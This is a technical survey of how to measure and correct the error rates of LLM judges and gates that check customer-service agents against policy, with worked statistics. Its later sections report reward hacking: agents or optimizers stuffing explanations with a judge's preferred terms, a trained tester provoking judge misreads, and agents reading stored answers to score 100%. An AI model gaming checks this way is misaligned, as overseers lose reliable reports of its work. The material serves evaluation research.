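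Narrower questions may make a judge more accurate, but they don't seem to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more of it when judges evaluated one criterion at a time than when they evaluated all of them together, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a single failure. This small difference probably doesn't justify returning to long lists of clauses, given the other problems with judging a whole policy at once.

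A program is not biased towards anyone's writing, but its errors are not independent from run to run. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied programs that marked a small model's answers to maths problems, eight per problem. Errors within each group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula above the eight answers counted as only 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered in answers written in particular forms, such as fractions and square roots, though Xin notes that differences in problem difficulty may also have contributed. Mistranslated policy clauses cause the same kind of clustering.

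An operator can often find the cause of a shared mistake by changing one thing and running the checker again. If adding the dispute record changes the verdict, the checker was missing evidence. If rewording the clause to state when the 24 hours end changes it, the clause was probably unclear. Replacing the agent's explanation with a neutral account of the same facts tests whether the agent's wording influenced the checker. A mistake that remains after all of these changes is more likely to come from training. Because verdicts can vary by chance, these tests are more reliable on a batch of known violations than on a single trace.

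## Estimating a checker's error rate with few or no labels

An airline needs violations to measure a checker's recall, and they are rare. If 2% of runs break the policy, 200 randomly chosen runs will contain about four violations, too few to tell a recall of 50% from one of 80%. Verdicts from other checkers cost much less than human labels, so the airline may hope to learn something about the checker's accuracy by comparing them.

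### What agreement between checkers can show

Suppose an airline runs two checkers on 1,000 stored runs. Both flag 72 of the runs, each flags another 48 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 832. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three of them are independent. The airline has five unknowns: the violation rate, two recalls and two specificities. Very different situations can therefore produce the same counts, as in this invented example:

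| Violations in 1,000 runs | Recall of each checker | Specificity of each checker | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | A third, equally good checker agrees with both flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 96% | 72 | 48 + 48 | 832 | 59 |
| 200 | 60% | 100% | 72 | 48 + 48 | 832 | 43 |

The last column shows how a third checker helps. Three checkers can give eight combinations of verdicts, which provide seven independent counts for seven unknowns. The equations have a solution if the checkers' errors are independent within each class. This means that among violations, a checker is equally likely to miss whether or not another checker misses, and the same goes for false alarms among compliant runs.

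Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write out the solution. Let p be the violation rate and let J be a checker's recall plus its specificity minus 1. The covariance of two checkers' verdicts is then p(1 − p)J₁J₂. For three checkers, the average product of the verdicts' deviations from their means, T, is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)J₁J₂J₃. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

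T² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

This ratio is 7.11 in the first row of the table, which gives a violation rate of 10%, and 2.25 in the second, which gives 20%. The solution also requires every checker to be better than guessing. Without this requirement, swapping the labels "violation" and "compliant" would fit the counts equally well.

Methods of this kind go back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper on estimating errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. Statisticians call them latent-class models because the true class of each case is hidden. The algorithm starts by guessing how likely each run is to be a violation and uses these guesses to estimate each checker's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

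The method fails when checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are violations, but all three checkers miss 20 of them because they misread the same clause. Each checker independently catches 90% of the other 80 and never raises a false alarm, so its true recall is 72%. The method would estimate 80 violations and a recall of 90%, which would produce exactly the same counts, so the error can't be detected from the counts alone.

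Medical researchers can sometimes defend the independence assumption. A study of typhoid tests in Nairobi, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, justifies it by noting that the three tests detect different antibodies and antigens. LLM judges, by contrast, all read the same trace and policy, and their errors are often correlated even across vendors. Repeated verdicts from one model are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between them for every model and prompt it examined, which made the standard latent-class model's estimates biased and overconfident. The paper corrects for this by adding a parameter for the correlation, but the correction fails when an LLM gives the same verdict every time.

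An operator with no labels could use a latent-class estimate as a rough guide, even though it may be biased. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Preferably, one of the three checkers would be a program, since a program fails for different reasons than a language model.

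*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without independence or some other outside information, any violation rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with any set of verdicts, because the verdicts might be unrelated to violations. Assuming that violations are flagged at least as often as compliant runs doesn't help, because the two could still be flagged equally often.

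### Disagreements that prove a checker is below standard

Disagreement between checkers can reveal errors without labels, even if the checkers' errors aren't independent. If two checkers give different verdicts on a run, one of them must be wrong. For example, Elkoussy and Perez used a rule and an LLM judge to check whether answers were supported. The two disagreed in 22.4% of cases, so at least one of them was wrong in at least half of those, or 11.2% of all cases.

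*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to a required standard. Suppose an airline wants each of its two checkers to be right on at least 80% of violations and at least 80% of compliant runs. For every possible number of violations, a program works out whether both checkers could have met the standard, given their verdicts. If no number would allow this, at least one checker is below standard.

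Suppose checker A flags 10 of 100 runs and checker B flags 50. If A caught 80% of the violations, there were at most 12 of them. If B passed 80% of the compliant runs, there were at least 38 violations. The two assumptions can't both be true, so the alarm goes off.

The alarm can't identify which checker is wrong. If the true number of violations is 10, B is wrong; if it is 50, A is wrong; and if it is 25, both are. The alarm also doesn't go off when two checkers miss the same violations, because agreement is always consistent with both being right. It also can't show whether the question has a right answer, which matters when a clause is unclear.

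Corrada-Emmanuel's example seems to contain an error. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The paper reports that no answer key would make both graders right on more than half of the pairs in each category. But if the first answer was better in 6 pairs, the second was better in 14, and 5 were ties, the published counts allow GPT-4 to have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, respectively, and the panel on 4, 14 and 3, all more than half. This doesn't affect the method's logic, but anyone who programs it should test the code on a case small enough to check by hand.

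### Correcting the flagged rate with a small labelled sample

With even a small labelled sample, an operator can estimate a checker's recall and specificity and use them to correct the share of runs it flags. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medical screening. The flagged runs consist of violations that the checker caught and compliant runs that it flagged by mistake:

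flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a checker with 50% recall flags 3% of runs, the estimate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated violation rate |
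|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 4.1% |
| 98% | 2.1% |
| 97% | 0% |
| 95% | −4.4% |

At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. The negative estimate in the last row is impossible, so either the assumed specificity is too low or chance produced unusually few false alarms. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say the method's two main faults are that it can produce negative estimates and that it treats recall and specificity as known exactly, although they also come from a sample.

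This second fault matters a great deal when violations are rare. If 200 labelled compliant runs include two false alarms, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 96.4% to 99.9%. Even if recall were known to be exactly 50%, the estimated violation rate could then range from zero to 5.8%. An operator may find it easier to defend minimum values for recall and specificity. Chen and colleagues show that if recall is at least 50% and specificity at least 99%, a flagged rate of 3% implies a violation rate between 2.0% and 6.0%, however the errors are related.

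The formula also fails when recall equals 1 − specificity, because the denominator is then zero. Such a checker flags violations and compliant runs at the same rate, so its flags don't help distinguish the two. Mohammadi's smaller step judge, which flagged almost every run, comes close to this.

If a checker flags nothing, the numerator is specificity − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative. This happened with the food-ordering agent's gate, described earlier. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a gate that flags nothing gives no basis for any correction. An estimate of zero would be reasonable if the gate were known to catch half of all defects, but it flagged none of the 23 confirmed ones, which suggests its recall is near zero. If recall were exactly zero and specificity were perfect, the formula would be zero divided by zero.

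### Turning an estimate into a test

Often an operator only needs to know whether an agent's violation rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit and certifies the agent only if the judge's verdicts would be unlikely under that assumption.

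Suppose an airline tolerates violations in at most 10% of runs. In 500 labelled runs, the judge catches 32 of 40 violations (80%) and wrongly flags 23 of 460 compliant runs (5%). An agent exactly at the limit would have this share of its runs flagged:

0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 12.5%

The airline can't simply certify any agent below 12.5%, because the 80% and 5% are estimates. The test subtracts a margin, which for a 5% risk of wrong certification is:

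margin = 1.645 × √( q(1 − q)/N + t²r(1 − r)/V + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/C )

Here q is the 12.5%, N is the number of runs with only the judge's verdict, and t is the tolerated rate. The judge's recall r comes from V labelled violations, and its false-alarm rate f from C labelled compliant runs. If N is 10,000, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the airline certifies the agent only if the judge flags fewer than 10.6% of the agent's runs. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, a flag rate of 10.6% corresponds to a violation rate of about 7.5%.

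More than 60% of the variance in this example comes from the false-alarm rate and about 30% from recall. Only 8% comes from the 10,000 judged runs, so judging another 10,000 would hardly help. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the difference between this test and one where the judge's error rates are known exactly. More labels would narrow the gap, as would knowing beforehand what range the error rates fall in.

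Using the judge can even make the test less powerful than one based on the labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge's verdicts add statistical power. If the agent's true violation rate is 7%, the judge in this example fails that condition, so the airline would do better to use only the 500 labels. A judge with 90% recall and 98% specificity would meet it, but many of the judges in the studies above fall well short of those rates.

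Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, where it kept the rate of wrong certifications near the 5% target. The guarantee is approximate because the proof allows an extra error, which shrinks with more labelled violations and compliant runs. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are for a good agent. The operator must also choose the judge with labels not used in the test, or the risk of wrong certification will exceed 5%.

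### Runs with known answers

Fault injection, which Mohammadi used on the refund desk, produces labels without reviewers because a program adds each fault to a correct run. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies the same technique to agents that read and write medical records. Software engineers have deliberately inserted bugs to evaluate their tests since the 1970s. The correct runs show how often a checker raises false alarms. Comparing its verdicts on each correct run and the faulty version, known as paired discrimination, shows whether it is responding to the fault.

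A checker's recall on injected faults may not hold for an agent's own mistakes. When Mohammadi reran the step judge, it flagged 44 of 50 injected early stops (88%) but only 6 of the 13 that a real agent made (46%). In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a resolution, whereas the program that injected the faults had always inserted a holding message. If this judge flagged 5% of live runs and had a specificity of 99%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate of early stops would be 4.6% using the recall from injected faults and 8.9% using the recall from real ones. Thirteen runs are too few to measure recall precisely, but the difference is large enough that an operator should check the recall from injected faults against some real violations before using it in the correction.

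Specificity can change too. The step judge raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, but it flagged four real-agent runs that a program had passed, each time because the agent had repeated a call. Real agents also tend to make several related mistakes in one run, while the program inserted only one per run. Injected faults are therefore better for finding which kinds of violation a checker cannot detect than for estimating how many it misses in live use.

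Another way to get known answers is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. If an airline rewords its policy without changing the meaning, a checker should give every run the same verdict as before. If a verdict changes, the checker was wrong under one of the two wordings, even if nobody knows which.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a safety policy changed judges' verdicts on 500 agent runs from two public collections. A language model rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, such as scope and exceptions. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts when asked the same question again, Weng and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun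 from the share that changed after a rewrite. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a rerun | Extra changes after any equivalent rewording | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changes after switching from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
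| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column is needed because rewording the policy would never affect a judge that ignored it. All five judges evidently read the policy, since almost every change in verdict was from "unsafe" to "safe". The figures from Weng and colleagues show that judges react much more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that they react to both with "comparable strength".

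The cosmetic effect is still large enough to matter, because the airline's cancellation policy consists largely of exceptions and someone will eventually reorganise it. Moving the exceptions changed about 14% of DeepSeek's verdicts, including changes that a rerun alone would produce. Two different verdicts on the same case can't both be right, so DeepSeek's error rate averaged over the two wordings was at least 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on a rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changes occurred on clear cases, but most of these could be the random variation seen on reruns.

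How the judges ranked on consistency also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the most consistent of the four smaller judges under one policy and the least consistent under another, so an operator should run the test with its own policy. Passing the test shows only that a judge is consistent, since a judge can misread a clause the same way however it is worded.

### Error rates measured on another agent

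When an airline switches to a new agent, the checker error rates it measured on the old one may no longer hold. Ameur and colleagues show why this can happen even if the checker isn't told which agent it is judging. The checker's accuracy may depend on the length of a run, the type of task or the number of tool calls, and agents differ in all of these.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they note that it does not prove that length caused the drop.

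The error from reusing old rates has an exact formula, which in terms of violations is:

bias = [ true rate × (actual recall − old recall) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − actual specificity) ] / (old recall + old specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker has 80% recall and 98% specificity on the airline's old agent, which breaks the policy in 4% of runs. The new agent breaks it in 5%, but its conversations are longer and the checker's recall on them is only 50%. If the airline corrects the new agent's rate using the old recall, the bias is 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.78, or −1.9 percentage points. The corrected rate would be 3.1%, and the airline would wrongly conclude that the new agent breaks the policy less often. Asking the checker several times and taking a majority vote might not help, because voting makes the checker wrong even more often on runs it usually gets wrong.

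One remedy, measuring error rates separately for each kind of run, needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs belonged to kinds with enough labels to use. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error in the estimated success rate was still 7.7 percentage points.

### Random audits

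Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling a random sample of the new agent's own runs instead. The checker's verdicts provide a first estimate, and the audited runs show how far it is off. Each run has a known chance of an audit, and each correction counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimate = average over all runs of [ prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of audit ]

The second term is zero for runs that nobody audits.

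Suppose a checker flags 300 of 10,000 runs as violations. Reviewers audit a random 10% of all runs and find 21 violations that the checker passed and 10 compliant runs that it flagged. Each audited run represents ten runs, so the estimate is 300 + 210 − 100 = 410 violations, or 4.1%. This estimate doesn't use the checker's recall or specificity, and it is unbiased even if the checker is poor or biased in favour of this agent. A poor checker only widens the confidence interval.

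However, a mediocre checker adds little information beyond the reviewers' labels. In this example, the 95% interval is about ±1.0 percentage points with the checker, compared with ±1.2 if the airline ignored it and only counted violations among the audited runs.

In a simulated comparison of four agents, the correction that reused error rates was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest average bias was below 0.3 points. Across 48 kinds of simulated runs, auditing 12% of them kept the average error at about 2 points.

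The protocol lets reviewers focus on runs where the checker's verdict is uncertain, as long as every run keeps some chance of an audit, including those the checker passes with high confidence. An operator first audits a random pilot sample to learn where the verdicts are least certain, then sets the audit probabilities for the remaining runs. In the simulations, auditing all runs at the same rate gave only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation, so an airline could reasonably use that simpler method.

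Watching the results and stopping when they look good is risky. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs, it contained the true rate at every point in only 53.5% of simulations. They propose a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. It contained the true rate at every point in 99.5% of simulations. The guarantee applies only while the agent stays the same, so the sequence has to be restarted after the agent is updated.

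These results come from simulations, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried the protocol on live judges. They also assume the reviewers' labels are correct.

### When the human labels are wrong or divided

Reviewers' mistakes affect every estimate based on their labels. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, recall measured against imperfect labels is a measure of agreement with the reviewers. Suppose 5% of runs are violations but reviewers overlook one in five of them. A checker with 50% recall and 99% specificity will flag some of the overlooked violations, and the airline will count these as false alarms. If the checker misses violations independently of the reviewers, its measured specificity falls to 98.5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then 4.0%, the rate the reviewers would have found by reading every run, rather than the true 5%.

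Having several people label each run helps catch oversights, but researchers must then combine their verdicts. They usually pool them into one label, such as the majority or the median, and measure a judge's agreement with that label. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used people's ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability to examine how this can make a judge look better than it is. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for ratings on a scale.

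He and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of how well change descriptions explained the reason for a change with human ratings. On the descriptions where raters disagreed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human ratings was 0.63. Agreement between each rater and the median of the other five was 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's 0.63 is unfair to the raters, because a median smooths out individual quirks.

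Testing a judge only on disputed cases can also make it look better than the human raters. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat the raters by 0.43. But these summaries were selected because the raters disagreed about them, so the raters were bound to score low, while the judge was not. He and colleagues tested this effect by putting one of the raters in the judge's place and using only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python.

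Across all items, the judges scored below the fairer human baseline on every criterion, though the gap for readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges.

These were ratings of quality, where several answers can be defensible, but people can also reasonably disagree about policy clauses such as "explicit yes". An airline that has three people label each run should therefore keep all three verdicts and measure the checker separately on unanimous and divided runs. If the checker passes a run that all three reviewers failed, it has probably missed a violation. If it agrees with one reviewer against the other two, the clause may be unclear, and the airline can fairly compare how often this happens with how often a single reviewer disagrees with the other two.

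## What happens when verdicts block actions or guide training

An airline can record a checker's verdicts for its statistics, use them to block or repair actions, or use them as a score for improving the agent. The same error rate does more harm in some of these uses than in others.

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 writes, of which 200 are forbidden, and the checker has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It passes 40 forbidden writes and flags 490 permitted ones. If the airline only records the verdicts, it can use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the flagged rate of 6.5% to the true rate of 2%. If the checker is a gate, the 490 false alarms delay or deny what customers were entitled to, about three times for every forbidden write the gate stops, and correcting the rate later doesn't help those customers.

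If a checker approves 20% of forbidden writes and blocks 5% of permitted ones, letting the agent retry can change both rates. Suppose the agent proposes the same write up to three times and the checker's errors are independent across attempts. A forbidden write then has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting through, and a permitted write has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of being blocked all three times. If the same cause misleads the checker on every attempt, the rates stay at 20% and 5%. Retries are therefore most useful when the agent also learns what it has to fix.

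Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward changes the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge passes any cancellation in which the agent writes "eligibility verified under policy", and the agent writes this in one run in a thousand. The flaw would hardly affect the judge's measured recall. But training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the agent could learn to write the phrase in most forbidden cancellations, and the judge would then report fewer violations because it was missing more of them.

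### A gate that reads the conversation

In *PolicyGuard*, by Kang, Yu and Hwang, the verifier mentioned earlier is a language model that reads the policy and the conversation, then passes or blocks each write. It also goes through a checklist for the tool and is instructed to trust only values that a tool result confirms, whatever the customer claims. An unmet checklist item doesn't force a block if the policy doesn't require that item in the case at hand. When the verifier blocks a call, it writes the agent one to three sentences on what is wrong and what to do next, and the conversation continues.

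Three agents attempted each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench four times. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so a stronger model could not account for any improvement. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved on all four attempts.

| Check before each write | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| Agent reviews its own write | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
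| ToolGuard's compiled guards | 52% | 58% | 44% |
| Verifier with the policy only | 48% | 74% | 50% |
| Verifier with the policy and checklist | 58% | 78% | 60% |

The full verifier raised the three agents' scores by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, or six, three and six tasks. The effect is statistically clear when the agents are pooled, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 alone runs from 2 to 24 points. Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. With the verifier, every agent solved all 24 on every attempt. On the 26 tasks that require a write, GPT-5.4 still solved five and Gemini six, while Sonnet went from 13 to 15.

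It matters that these numbers did not fall, since a verifier that blocked everything would also do well on the refusals. Kang and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, when they removed the messages between customer and agent from the policy-only verifier's prompt. This left just the tool calls and results, so the verifier could no longer see whether the customer had confirmed anything. GPT-5.4 then handled 99% of the refusal attempts correctly instead of 96%, but the verifier let no writes through in the 104 runs that needed one.

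In the self-check, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed write using the same policy and checklist. This gained 4 points, compared with 12 for a separate verifier running on the same model. Separate review seems to have helped even when the verifier used the same model, although the difference is only four tasks and Kang and colleagues tested it with only one agent.

In this test, ToolGuard's guards could look up data but did not see the conversation. They blocked 71% to 79% of attempted writes, compared with 37% to 58% for the full verifier, and two of the three agents did worse with the guards than with no check. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as impossible to check from a call's arguments alone. By their classification, ten of the 29 need only a database look-up, which a program can do, so only the other 19 need the conversation.

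The verifier made mistakes too. In one Gemini run, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because this was not the literal answer "yes". Gemini solved that task on all four attempts without the verifier, but only once with it. In the tasks that called for a refusal, the verifier approved two invalid writes, both times because it accepted an unsupported claim by the agent, such as that a gift card covered the fare difference. The booking software rejected both writes.

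The checks added 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model, and helped much less outside the airline domain. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the full version solved one more task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom domains. When the verifier had only the policy, the agent solved six fewer retail tasks and five fewer telecom tasks.

### A gate that lost the evidence

Im tested gates on the airline and retail tasks of the same benchmark and found no significant reduction in forbidden writes. This experiment, which produced the 2,160 runs used to compare evaluators, had four conditions. One had no gate. In another, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed write against the policy, but the system only recorded its objections. In a third, the agent received the objections and could revise the write up to twice, and then the last draft went ahead. In the strictest condition,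 the gate blocked a draft that still failed and ended the run by transferring the customer to a person.

Without a gate, 60 of 540 runs contained a forbidden write, 58 of them in the airline domain. Im paired each ungated run with a run of the same task under the strictest gate. For airline agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, only the ungated run had a forbidden write in 11 pairs, and only the gated run had one in four. For those built on GPT-4.1, each outcome occurred in nine pairs. In retail, where there was little to prevent, the gate seemed to do harm. With GPT-4.1, only the ungated run made the right decision about whether to write in 17 pairs, and only the gated run did in four. None of these differences was significant after correcting for the eight tests Im ran.

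In one of the retail runs, a customer asked for an order change that the policy allowed, and the agent looked up the order and proposed the change. The verifier received only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. The order's status was at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, so it was cut off. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the gate then ended the run. From the second rejection on, the verifier's reason was that the status "is not confirmed by the conversation". Im's LLM judge read the polite conversation and passed it.

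In a second run, the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, so the system shortened it to the last eight messages. This removed the step where the customer had proved their identity. The agent gave up after three rejections. The log recorded no block, so an operator who counted only blocked writes would have missed the failure.

In retail, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline domain, which fits the worse results in retail. Im did not repair the digest and repeat the experiment, so it isn't known how many runs the cut affected.

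The cut also explains only part of the result, the rejection of valid writes. Under the strictest gate, a forbidden write could take effect only if the verifier approved it, so the forbidden writes that remained were false passes. A missing fact may have caused some of them, but a lenient verifier seems a more likely cause. The same model, used as a judge with the policy, had passed all 11 forbidden writes in Im's labelled sample, and the gate ended only 15 of 540 runs.

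### Why the two results differ

The experiments used the same benchmark but differed in almost everything else:

| | PolicyGuard | Im's strictest gate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Same model as the agent, from 2025 or 2026 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Rules in the prompt | Policy and a checklist for each tool | Policy |
| Evidence | Whole conversation, with messages over 1,500 characters shortened | Last 20 or 8 messages, each cut at 800 characters |
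| After a block | Advice, and the conversation continues | Up to two revisions, then the run ends |
| Main measure | Tasks solved on all four attempts | Forbidden writes in single runs |

In Kang and colleagues' other experiments, replacing the GPT-5.4 verifier with GPT-5.4 mini cut the gain from 12 points to 6. Removing the checklist left a gain of only 2 points for each agent, and Im's verifier had no checklist. A weaker verifier with a less specific prompt could therefore explain most of the contrast in the airline domain. The evidence limit probably matters more for retail, where the PolicyGuard verifier would have received the whole 1,304-character order record.

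The choice of measure also contributes. Counting a task as solved only when the agent succeeds on all four attempts rewards consistency. Gemini's average success on single attempts was 70.0% without the verifier and 69.5% with it, so a measure based on single attempts would have shown no gain for that agent. Im also tested each agent separately, and the split of 11 pairs against four could reflect a real reduction that the experiment was too small to confirm. Repeating Im's test with uncut messages, and then with a stronger verifier, would separate two of these explanations.

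*NOMOS* directly compares a rebuilt PolicyGuard-style verifier with a gate compiled from the policy. The verifier refused about half of the proposed writes (173 of 347), but task success did not differ significantly between the two. The compiled gate decided in microseconds without calling a model. A program that reads the database before each write, as in *Reason Less, Verify More*, can also check an order's status even if the transcript has been shortened, but it still needs another way to check confirmations.

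Before deploying a gate, an operator can check for wrongful blocks by replaying writes known to be valid. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes such a test on the airline tasks, in which a compiled gate blocked none of the 49 writes in the reference answers. An airline could replay past writes that its staff have approved. A replay that included the full stored conversations would probably have exposed the 800-character cut.

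### Rewarding what a judge flags

A gate's mistakes affect the actions it checks, while a reward can teach a model to produce more of the cases a judge gets wrong. Mishra and colleagues saw this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play the customer and provoke a booking agent into violations. The agent did not change during training. Programs scored 16 of the 20 policies, and the over-strict LLM judge described earlier helped score the other four.

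The training method GRPO samples several messages at the same point in a conversation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It produced the rise mentioned earlier, from 133 to 302 changes that the judge flagged as made without confirmation. A program verified none of these flags. The simulated customer had apparently become better at drawing out replies that the judge misread. The count did not rise in this way under DPO, which learns only from the best and worst message in each sample, but the comparison covers only one trained model per method.

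Faulty checks had little effect on the final results. The second violation of the same policy earned half as much reward as the first, and later ones earned none, which limited what the trained model could gain from one faulty check. When Mishra and colleagues rescored the best models with programs alone, the number of policies for which the models had found violations fell from 12 to 11.

Here the trained model was a tester. If an airline trained its agent to avoid the same judge's flags, the agent might learn not to discuss bookings at all, since that would easily prevent false alarms about confirmation. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which the trained model learns to refuse where several judges share doubts. Using a panel of judges does not remove this effect. The paper also finds that a trick spreads beyond the training cases if it is tied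 to a form of answer, but not if it is tied to one answer. So the airline should worry more about a stock phrase that the judge accepts than about a single mislabelled booking.

A second judge that isn't used for the reward can reveal when a model is exploiting the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on an ordinary LLM judge received rising scores from it, while their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

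### Higher scores through phrasing

The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. In Wahi's system for rewriting agents' instructions, an optimizer keeps the versions that score better. Some contract-review agents in the system had to explain each problem they found, and a judge compared their explanations with a human reviewer's. After the optimizer told one agent to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms, the share of its explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at identifying problems.

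The optimizer also acted on an error that came from a software fault rather than a judge. The fault had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly flagged the omission, the scoring counted this as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In an ordinary audit, the wrong label would have produced one wrong score. In early tests on 47 contract cases, agents found answers stored in their working folders and scored 100%. They scored 68.1% once they had no access to files.

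Wahi also tried to improve a judge, which rated code on a five-point scale. At the start, the judge matched the reference rating for 46.3% of 54 code folders. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for serious defects and added verification steps, but agreement never rose above 46.3% and ended at 42.6%. In the sixth round, the only change was to make the judge write its rationale before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. A model writes its output in order, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it. The PolicyGuard verifier also goes through its checklist before giving a verdict.

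This gain amounts to only three more folders than at the start, or five more than in the fifth round. Wahi says repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People had rated only 15 of the 54 folders, and a model calibrated on those ratings rated the rest. Prompt changes tuned on 15 folders reached 80% agreement on those folders, compared with 51.9% on the full set.

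This account is a field report by one author, based on private systems and a single family of models. Its ten test sets contain 9 to 100 cases each, and most have fewer than 20. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they do.

### What separated roles and held-out cases leave open

Wahi's remedy divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts new instructions, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes, and program checks can reject a draft even if the reviewer approves it. After each change, the system repeats the tests and restores the old instructions if the score drops. Agents under test have no access to files, so they cannot read the stored answers. Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect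 score is a sign of cheating.

When a test set is large enough, the system holds out some cases. The models that propose and review changes never see these cases, so a rise in the training score alone suggests that the new instructions only fit the training cases. On the largest set, the training score rose by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement, but the held-out gain was two cases out of 19.

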